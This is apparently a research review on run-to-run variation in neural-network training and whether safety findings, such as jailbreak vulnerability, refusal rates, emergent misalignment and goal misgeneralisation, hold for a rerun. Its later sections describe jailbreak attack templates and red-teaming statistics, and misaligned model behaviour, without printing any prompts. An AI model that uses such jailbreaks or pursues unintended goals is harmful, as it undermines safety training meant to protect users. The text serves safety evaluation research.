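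The stability check is reasonable as a first indication, but three runs are too few to measure the spread in accuracy. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 14 percentage points. The system also selects for accuracy, so accuracy is the property most likely to repeat. The check doesn't compare the tools that the three runs invented, their code or their behaviour on other kinds of task.

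There is some evidence that agents with similar scores on one benchmark can perform very differently on another. Zhang and colleagues compared the best agent from their SWE-bench run with the best agent from a Polyglot run, both descended from the same initial agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first solved 28.9% of the tasks and the second solved 30.7%, but on SWE-bench they solved 50.0% and 24.5%. Because a different benchmark guided each search, the gap doesn't measure the effect of chance.

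A feature that appears in every run may still work better in some runs than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that agents could build the same kind of editing tool in very different ways, with very different effects on performance. A useful comparison between reruns of language-model systems would therefore record at least which features appeared, how the agents implemented them, and how each implementation affected the score.

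### The same output from a different network

Two networks can also produce the same output but have different internal structures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make this claim about networks found by open-ended human selection and networks trained by gradient descent towards a specified output. In open-ended human selection, people repeatedly choose the variants they find interesting, without a fixed target.

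They hypothesize that training towards a specific objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the network handles information that belongs together in separate pieces, and entangled when functions that should be independent interfere with each other. Two networks could draw identical faces and still differ in this way. One adjustment might widen both eyes in an orderly network, while a fractured network might need a separate adjustment for each eye. If the fractured network were also entangled, widening an eye might distort the chin.

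This compares two methods, so it doesn't measure how much reruns of either one differ. Open-ended selection might produce orderly networks reliably or only by luck. It could plausibly do so reliably, because people choosing among variants have more to work with if the variants change in coherent ways, so a lineage with an orderly structure may be chosen more often. Human selection would then favour that structure even though nobody looks at the network itself. If this is right, systems such as POET might not share the advantage, even though they are open-ended, because each POET robot learns by optimising its score on a course.

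The difference matters once someone changes the network or its circumstances. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two internal representations can look the same under ordinary observation but respond differently to an intervention. Two runs of POET could likewise produce robots that cross the same course with the same movements, but one might fall if a leg were slightly heavier. Comparing their scores or gaits on the original course would not reveal this. Researchers would have to change the leg, or some of the network's weights, and see what else changed.

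## How different are neural networks trained the same way?

How much the networks differ depends largely on how they get their data. In supervised learning, a network sees the same labelled examples whatever answers it gives. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward, so the agent's early behaviour determines what data it sees next. An agent that happens to find a reward early can learn from it, while an otherwise identical agent with a different random seed may spend the same time where there is no reward.

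Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much scores varied across 100 runs per task. They divided the difference between the 95th- and 5th-percentile scores by the full range of scores. This spread never exceeded 5% for supervised networks, but it averaged 29% over 21 simulated robot tasks for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

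### The seed problem in reinforcement learning

For years, researchers usually reported averages over a handful of runs, which hide this spread. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that anyone shown them would have thought one came from a better algorithm. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, though this probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent.

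Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) showed in *Let's Play Again* that an average score also mixes variation between training runs with variation between games played by the same agent. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari video games and had every agent play 100 games. In one set of Space Invaders agents, the pooled scores had two peaks because different seeds had produced agents of different quality. On Q*bert, the scores of single agents had two peaks, so that pattern was not a difference between runs. The overall Q*bert average of about 2,425 points was among the least common scores.

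Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, worked out how many training runs are needed to compare algorithms reliably. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a team with less computing power would have reported. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, but a reliable median required 50 to 100. The published ranking of two of the algorithms may have been reversed.

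Small samples can also make a method look more repeatable than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On two of those tasks, the margin of error was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the three happened to agree. The three runs that tested POET and the three that tested the Darwin Gödel Machine could also have agreed by luck.

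When a run fails, it often fails completely. On one of Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. It failed in 30% of the PPO runs, and the scores from those runs formed a separate cluster near zero. The task gives no reward until the pendulum is nearly upright, so an agent that never gets it there by accident probably has nothing to learn from.

The usual summary, an average with a standard deviation, can hide such a cluster. If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score zero, the average is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. A chart showing one standard deviation either side of the average would run from 193 to 927 and leave out every failed run.

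Longer training didn't make the PPO runs more alike. Their spread was 33% over the last 100,000 of their 10 million steps, slightly more than over the whole of training. TD-MPC, which learns to predict its surroundings and plans with those predictions, had a spread of about 12%, much lower than PPO's but still more than twice the highest figure for supervised networks.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) gives some support to the idea that runs differ because agents influence their own data. Its agents learned from a fixed record of past behaviour, and their success rates typically had a standard deviation of only 5 to 7 percentage points across seeds. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and the figure is an average over poor settings as well as good ones. For two of the four algorithms, the more successful settings often varied more across seeds.

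### Runs that start from a trained model

Reinforcement learning on language models usually starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, and runs that start this way stay much closer together. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to find the part of a screen that an instruction refers to. Three runs from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) finished within 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of each other on three tests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code. The standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for models with 7 billion weights, and at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion.

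Reinforcement learning can also be nearly as consistent across runs as supervised learning. *SD-Search* (2026) compared three ways of training a small language model to answer questions by searching for information, with five runs of each. The standard deviation of average accuracy across runs was 0.8 percentage points for both reinforcement-learning methods and 0.7 for the supervised one.

These runs are like copies of a Pólya urn made after 100 draws. Their agreement indicates that the last stage of training adds little variation to the score, but it doesn't show how much the models would differ if each had also learned language from scratch.

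Some variation in published scores comes from testing, not training. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each. The same model's scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, varied by up to 15 percentage points. *WinDOM* avoided this variation by having the model always choose the most probable word.

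### Equal scores, different behaviour

Runs with similar training scores can score very differently when tested. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach goals in an 8×8 environment. One run averaged 36% success during training and 64% when tested, while another averaged 37% during training and 39% when tested.

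D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many networks with about equally low average error on new examples of the kind they trained on. Since the procedure selects only for low error on such examples, the random seed can determine which of these networks it returns. If the networks behave differently on other kinds of input, the seed also determines that behaviour.

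Rerunning the training helps to distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that misleads every run. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and a network can learn to rely on the ink. Because the ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, we would expect every run to use it and to go wrong in the same way when it is missing. With underspecification, runs go wrong in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between seeds in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They used stress tests, whose inputs are chosen to reveal what a network relies on.

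In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times, training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT, and only the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples varied.

On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentences on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. On sentences with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

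The runs differed mainly in how much they relied on shared words. They were fairly consistent in five of the six categories of HANS and varied dramatically only in the one where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Presumably such sentences were too rare in the training data for this habit to affect the score much. Lenski's bacteria likewise varied much more on some unfamiliar foods than on glucose.

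Training runs can get different test scores even when they are about equally good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on pairs of sentences. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over all the sentence pairs that the test set might have contained. Most of the spread therefore came from which test pairs each run happened to get right. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

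### Language models trained from scratch

The 100 fine-tunings shared everything BERT had learned in pre-training. Few researchers have repeated pre-training itself, mainly because of the cost. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models for research, estimated that a rigorous study with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended that family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own initial weights and its own ordering of the data. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs of the same size, but the individual answers were less so.

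Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. The formula is κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *c* is the share expected by chance. The models ended with a κ of about 0.5. On questions with four equally likely options, *c* is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two models chose the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

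Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, even though the models were becoming more accurate over much of that period. All the runs may have first learned the same crude rules, such as favouring common words, and then refined them differently. Larger models might agree more, because these small models often have to guess, and guesses are less likely to match than predictions based on what the models have learned.

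Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were among the ten largest models and had sudden spikes in loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. If one run in 25 is an outlier like these, a set of ten runs has only about a one-in-three chance of including one.

Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pre-trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights. Each model had 7 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the largest PolyPythias model. Rewriting multiple-choice questions as text to complete often reduced the variance in scores for models of this size, so some of the apparent difference between runs depends on the format of the questions.

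### When is a network's course fixed?

Biologists restart populations from frozen samples to find out when an outcome became likely. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used a similar method on neural networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of the data.

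They blended the final weights of two copies to see whether both had reached the same solution. The blends are (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and α is between 0 and 1. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible set of weights. If all the blends work about as well as the two trained networks, the networks lie in the same valley and are called linearly connected. If some blends do much worse, a ridge separates the networks.

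Copies of a network made at the very start of training usually ended up separated by a ridge of higher error, while copies made later ended in the same valley. This change came about 3% of the way through training for a small image classifier and about 20% of the way through for a larger one trained on more varied photographs.

Two networks can compute the same thing and still have a ridge between them. For example, suppose a network has two internal units, one computing max(0, *x*) and the other max(0, −*x*), and adds their outputs to get |*x*|. Swapping the units doesn't change the result. But if the weights of the original and swapped networks are averaged, the input weights of +1 and −1 cancel, and the averaged network outputs zero for every *x*.

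Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, allowed for this by also comparing networks after matching up their units. They found a chaotic phase at the start of training, when extremely small changes to the weights reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions. The effect faded quickly. Summers and Dinneen changed their single weight at the start, when a tiny change has the most effect.

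*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 fine-tuned BERTs by whether their weights could be blended. These groups were essentially the same as those based on the networks' scores on the sentences with shared words. Networks that had learned some grammar lay in one valley, and networks that relied on word overlap lay in another.

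All these networks started from the same pre-trained model, so pre-training had not determined which valley each run would enter. Training on a new task evidently allowed the runs to diverge. An open-ended system keeps changing its tasks, so it may have no single early phase after which the outcome is settled.

Researchers use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a final model's behaviour is to the details of its training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post, gives this definition and raises two questions about it, how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well a different run does. In Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers, the middle of a run predicts which valley it ends in, but a separate run generally ends in another valley. Similarly, the middle of a Pólya urn run predicts its end, but a separate run generally ends differently.

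### The case for convergence

Networks with different weights could still have similar internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode their inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. Their main reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.

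One study compared pairs of networks by taking an item, such as a captioned photograph, finding which other items each network encoded as most similar to it, and counting how many of these neighbours the two networks shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. This goes beyond agreement between reruns, because the networks differed in design and data. However, the text and images are not fully independent, because people decide both what to photograph and what to write about.

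The best match between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign that the networks still differ a great deal.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's depth and width, even when the networks are no more alike. A deeper network has more layers to compare, for example, so the best match among them tends to be higher by chance. Once they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall structure of the representations disappeared. Networks still placed the same items close together, which is consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis.

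Similar circuits also seem to recur. A circuit is a set of network components that together do an identifiable job. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. In PolyPythias, the models began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, about when other researchers had seen induction heads form. Van der Wal and colleagues infer that core functions emerge at a consistent stage whatever the seed or model size. The inference is indirect, because it matches the timing of behaviour in these runs to circuits found in other studies.

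Networks with similar circuits and representations can still use the same information differently and give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and sentiment from their models' representations. The classifiers' results were similar across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately in their answers.

### Which properties repeat

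In supervised learning and in language models, loss, average accuracy on familiar material and much of the information the networks encode usually repeat across runs. The exact weights, many individual answers and the shortcuts the networks use in unfamiliar cases often vary. This largely fits the distinction between selected and unselected properties. The main exception is reinforcement learning from scratch, where even the rewarded score can fail to repeat because some runs never find the reward, much as most of Lenski's bacterial populations did not evolve the ability to use citrate.

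*Why2Speak* (2026) comes close to testing the distinction directly, because it measures how much a model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes down under two different rewards. One reward was for accuracy, and the other was meant to make the reasoning faithful, so that the action follows from it. Each reward had three runs, with the following estimates of dependence.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
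|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Under the accuracy reward, which did not target this property, even the sign of the estimate depended on the seed. The standard deviation was 0.091, compared with 0.024 under the faithfulness reward. The accuracy reward was expected to produce the larger spread, but six runs are weak evidence. If both rewards produced the same spread and the estimates were normally distributed, a difference this large would occur about one time in eight.

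Researchers can also mistake the effect of a new seed for the effect of a new fine-tuning recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared recipes for fine-tuning a language model, assuming that repeating one would give the same score, and then tested that assumption by changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted, which doesn't account for that variation. Some of the reported differences between recipes were too small to distinguish from the effect of changing the seed.

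## Does a safety finding about one run hold for a rerun?

A safety test is run on one trained model, so applying its result to a rerun assumes that the rerun would produce a model with the same property. Average scores usually repeat across runs, but behaviour on the unusual inputs that safety testers look for often varies. A finding about average scores is therefore more likely to hold for a rerun than a finding about unusual inputs.

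| Finding | Example from the first run | A rerun contradicts it if |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The model complies with 28% of harmful requests | The new model complies with 40% |
| Triggers | One phrasing gets past its refusals more often than any other | A different phrasing works best |
| Mechanism | Its refusals depend on one pattern of internal activity | The new model refuses as often, but for another internal reason |
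| Goal | In unfamiliar mazes, the agent heads for yellow objects | The new agent heads for objects of a certain shape |

The evidence on all four comes from models trained on fixed data or for a fixed reward, so applying it to agents from open-ended search is an inference.

### Samples of one model and runs of one recipe

A model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four language models, 20 times each, with varying amounts of randomness. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 answers 92.5% of the time.

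Answers sampled from one model vary, and a tester can reduce the effect of this variation by collecting more of them. But more answers from the same model don't show how a rerun would differ. A useful experiment on reruns has to measure both the variation between samples and the variation between runs, then subtract the first from the second.

### Do reruns fail on the same jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

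Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of language models with 1 billion weights each. The collection contains three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets, and the three runs differ only in their seed, which sets both the initial weights and the data order. The researchers put each of these 75 models through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This gave them 150 models from 25 recipes that differed only in their pretraining text.

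Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model judged which answers were refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals, and its profile is the set of its vulnerabilities to all the prompts. Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if two models' vulnerabilities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

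With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would have slightly different profiles. To remove this sampling variation and leave the differences between models, Chang and colleagues divided the measured correlation *r* by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the correlation we would expect between it and a second profile made from fresh answers by the same model. If two profiles correlate at 0.76 and each has a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.76/0.95, or 0.80.

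| What the two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and different run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, fail on almost the same prompts. Using a new pretraining run lowers the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and also changing the pretraining data lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

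Much of the remaining agreement has little to do with ancestry. All the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest attacks, so any two profiles will be fairly similar. Chang and colleagues removed this common part using 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are standard wordings that can be wrapped around any request. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both, leaving only the effect of the particular combination. This raised the difference between twins and separate runs on these prompts from 0.210 to 0.525. Reruns therefore differ more in which combinations defeat them than in the general strength of each template.

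Broad conclusions about triggers hold up better than precise ones. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on two others. The prompts worked 99.4% as often on a twin and 93.1% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe. A tester's effective jailbreaks would therefore still mostly work after a rerun.

The ranking of attacks is much less stable. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on its twin in 67% of pairs, but it was the most effective on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, but the same noise affects twins. A lead of 10 to 20 percentage points for one template over another reversed in 2.2% of comparisons between twins and in 25.3% of comparisons between separate runs. Even leads of more than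 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time between runs. A developer who defends only against the most effective attack on the first model may therefore miss the most effective attack on its successor.

A profile is distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. Given one twin's profile, Chang and colleagues picked out the other twin from all 75 runs every time, and they still did so 98% of the time using a random set of 50 prompts. They succeeded much less often at identifying the pretraining data from a run they had not used as a reference, getting 24 of 50 cases right, compared with two expected from guessing.

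This pattern roughly fits the distinction between selected and unselected properties. Safety training directly rewards refusing the kinds of request it contains, and all the models learned to refuse plain requests. It has much less control over unusual combinations of request and wording, and the models vary there. Twins came out almost alike even on those combinations, though their safety training started from the same examples each time. The chance differences that mattered had mostly arisen earlier, in pretraining.

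### Does keeping the seed help?

In principle, a team could avoid these differences by reusing the original seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of their models twice more from the same seed, on their own hardware. Both reruns began with exactly the same weights as the original and saw the same data in the same order.

The resulting models were only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. The average correlation across the three runs from one seed was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for twins of the same recipe. Two further runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original, with no detectable increase in similarity in either case.

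The cause is rounding on the chips, which the seed doesn't control. In short test runs from one seed, the weights already differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step, and by about 2% after 100 steps. In a smaller model with 150 million weights, Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two runs' weights, relative to the size of one set. After 1,250 steps, with more than nine tenths of training still to come, this distance was 1.12 for two runs from the same seed and 1.41 for runs from different seeds. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would also be about √2, or 1.41, apart, so the runs with a common seed had already lost much of their initial similarity.

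Saving the weights preserves a safety finding, but saving only the seed and the code mostly does not. The evidence for this is narrower than the evidence for the main result because all the same-seed reruns were of a single model.

Researchers usually repeat safety training, which takes less compute than pretraining. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, one pretraining rerun took about 745 GPU-hours, while safety training took about 30. But repeating safety training changed which jailbreaks worked much less than repeating pretraining did. A team that repeats only safety training could see near-perfect agreement between runs and wrongly conclude that a complete rerun would agree as well.

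### How far the jailbreak result extends

The difference between twins and separate runs also appeared in smaller models. For one recipe, it was 0.204 with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with 1 billion. The difference barely changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public datasets.

Errors by the automatic judge could have inflated the agreement between twins, because twins often give nearly identical answers and the judge would make the same mistake on both. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Twins still agreed more than separate runs did, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's.

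The judge missed many refusals. Its labels put the models' average compliance with the jailbreak prompts at 53%, but Chang and colleagues reduced this estimate to 28% after an audit. The comparison between runs is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

All the models had the same basic design and the same type of safety training, which did not include reinforcement learning. The safety-training seed might matter more for models that go through a long stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. None of the models had more than 1 billion weights, and training compute rises steeply with size. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

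Research outside safety supports the same conclusion. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data, using three seeds for each combination. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, and changing the seed added only a little variation. But the two pretrained models had different designs and had learned from different text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the run from that of the recipe. Chang and colleagues were able to separate these effects because they had three runs of every recipe.

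### Do failure rates repeat?

Pretraining data matters more for how often a model fails than for which jailbreak prompts work. Chang and colleagues estimate that the data accounts for 49% of the variance in their models' overall vulnerability to jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data's share. Still, about half of the variation in the overall failure rate comes from chance differences between training runs.

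Comparing two recipes by testing one model from each is risky. Chang and colleagues found that such comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across recipes. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduces the standard error to 1.99 points (3.44/√3).

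The fine-tuning seed can also change a failure rate noticeably. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open language models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, but the size of the effect varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

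That was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and part of it may come from sampling. If the 440 answers are independent, a score near 0.78 has a standard error of about two percentage points, so five tests of a single model would typically span four or five points. Fraser and colleagues also tested one model of each kind five times and found enough variation to affect a researcher's conclusions. When they had every model output its most probable words, which removes nearly all sampling variation, results still differed somewhat between seeds.

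Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, separated the two kinds of chance for image generators. They trained five generators on a dataset in which 1.2% of the images were unsafe, and five more on the same dataset with those images removed. Each generator produced 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, mostly from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

| Training data | Average unsafe rate | Range of the five generators' averages | Share of variance due to the training seed |
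|---|---|---|---|
| With unsafe images | 21.8% | 21.6% to 22.0% | 6% |
| Unsafe images removed | 17.7% | 14.5% to 19.3% | 55% |

Removing the unsafe images from the training data lowered the average but made the results vary more between runs. This may be because training teaches a generator to reproduce its data, which makes unsafe images more likely in every run if the data contains them. If the data contains none, a generator can still combine safe elements into an unsafe picture, but training neither encourages nor discourages this directly, so the ability would be an unselected property and could vary more between runs.

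The published figures may contain a copying error, because the first row and first column of measurements are the same in both conditions. Leaving out that row and column makes little difference, as the training seed then accounts for about 5% and 54% of the variance in the two conditions.

Friedrich and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the average rate after filtering. That is about as narrow as the interval would be if all 25 measurements were independent, but they came from only five training runs. Counting each run once widens the interval to about 15.3% to 20.1%. Filtering still clearly lowers the average rate, since the corresponding interval for the unfiltered generators is 21.6% to 22.0%.

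In a separate check, Friedrich and colleagues retrained with only two seeds and found final rates within 0.4 percentage points of each other. These were the two seeds that gave the lowest rates among the five filtered generators, so anyone who saw only this pair could have thought the rate was lower and more stable than it was.

### A failure that appears with some seeds

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it in 12 open language models with several seeds and found it consistently across seeds in only two. It tended to appear late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The finding can therefore depend on the length of fine-tuning as well as on the seed.

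*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work implied, and attributes this partly to the choice of data and test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points to more regularity. It varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning also helped predict its scores on individual questions afterwards. The starting model may therefore largely determine where misalignment appears, as it did for jailbreaks, but neither result measures the effect of a new pretraining run.

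With one run per condition, we can easily mistake a seed effect for an effect of the data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Each figure comes from 1,344 answers, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain why the finance model's rate was seven points higher. But that gap is smaller than the one Fraser and colleagues found between two seeds. We would need several finance models and several sports models to show that the topic was responsible.

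### Does a rerun pursue the same thing?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. For example, an agent trained to reach a yellow line may have learned to seek either yellow things or lines. Training can't distinguish these goals if every line is yellow and nothing else is.

In earlier work by Di Langosco and colleagues, agents trained in a maze usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which suggested a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which reduced each run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

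In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Only the seed differed between runs, and it set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, as before, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it over the yellow gem, while others chose the gem. Most still reached an object efficiently, so a test of competence would not have revealed which goal they had learned.

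The agents were probably responding to individual colour channels. An agent receives separate numbers for red, green and blue, and a screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only for red or only for green. One that looks only for red will notice the yellow gem and miss a green line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, about half chose each. An agent's choice in that test explained 56% of the variance in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line. The apparent general preference for colour was largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which the seed could change.

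Some goals were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An outlier that occurs once in 512 runs has less than a 2% chance of appearing in a set of ten. Its true frequency is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched the results for oddities, and with so many measurements per agent, at least one agent was likely to look odd in some respect.

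A rerun should be more likely to produce the intended goal again if training contains situations that reward that goal over the alternatives. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using the example of a mouse that is meant to look for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese.

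Suppose the score in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share α of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α from its average score. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average, it can accept this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000 and ε is 0.01, training hardly penalises the wrong goal. The theorem shows that such an agent can pass, but it doesn't give the share of runs that would produce one.

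Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a remedy in which a second program chooses mazes with high regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner, which makes the mouse's regret large. They proved that an agent within ε of the best possible result under this method is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, such methods led to the wrong goal less often than training on random mazes, but did not always prevent it.

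Of the work on learned goals, this comes closest to open-ended search, because the tasks change in response to the agent, as they do in POET. It suggests that an open-ended system could make the intended goal a selected property, which would then tend to recur across runs. But the guarantee requires a reward that correctly identifies the intended goal in the unusual mazes, and a process without a fixed objective may have no such reward. A system that searches for novelty could also generate many mazes that all have the cheese in the corner.

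### Does an explanation transfer?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding what causes it inside the network. Some researchers, whose work Chang and colleagues summarise, trace a language model's refusals to a single direction in its internal activity, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers its units produce. Others describe several directions, or separate signals for harm and refusal.

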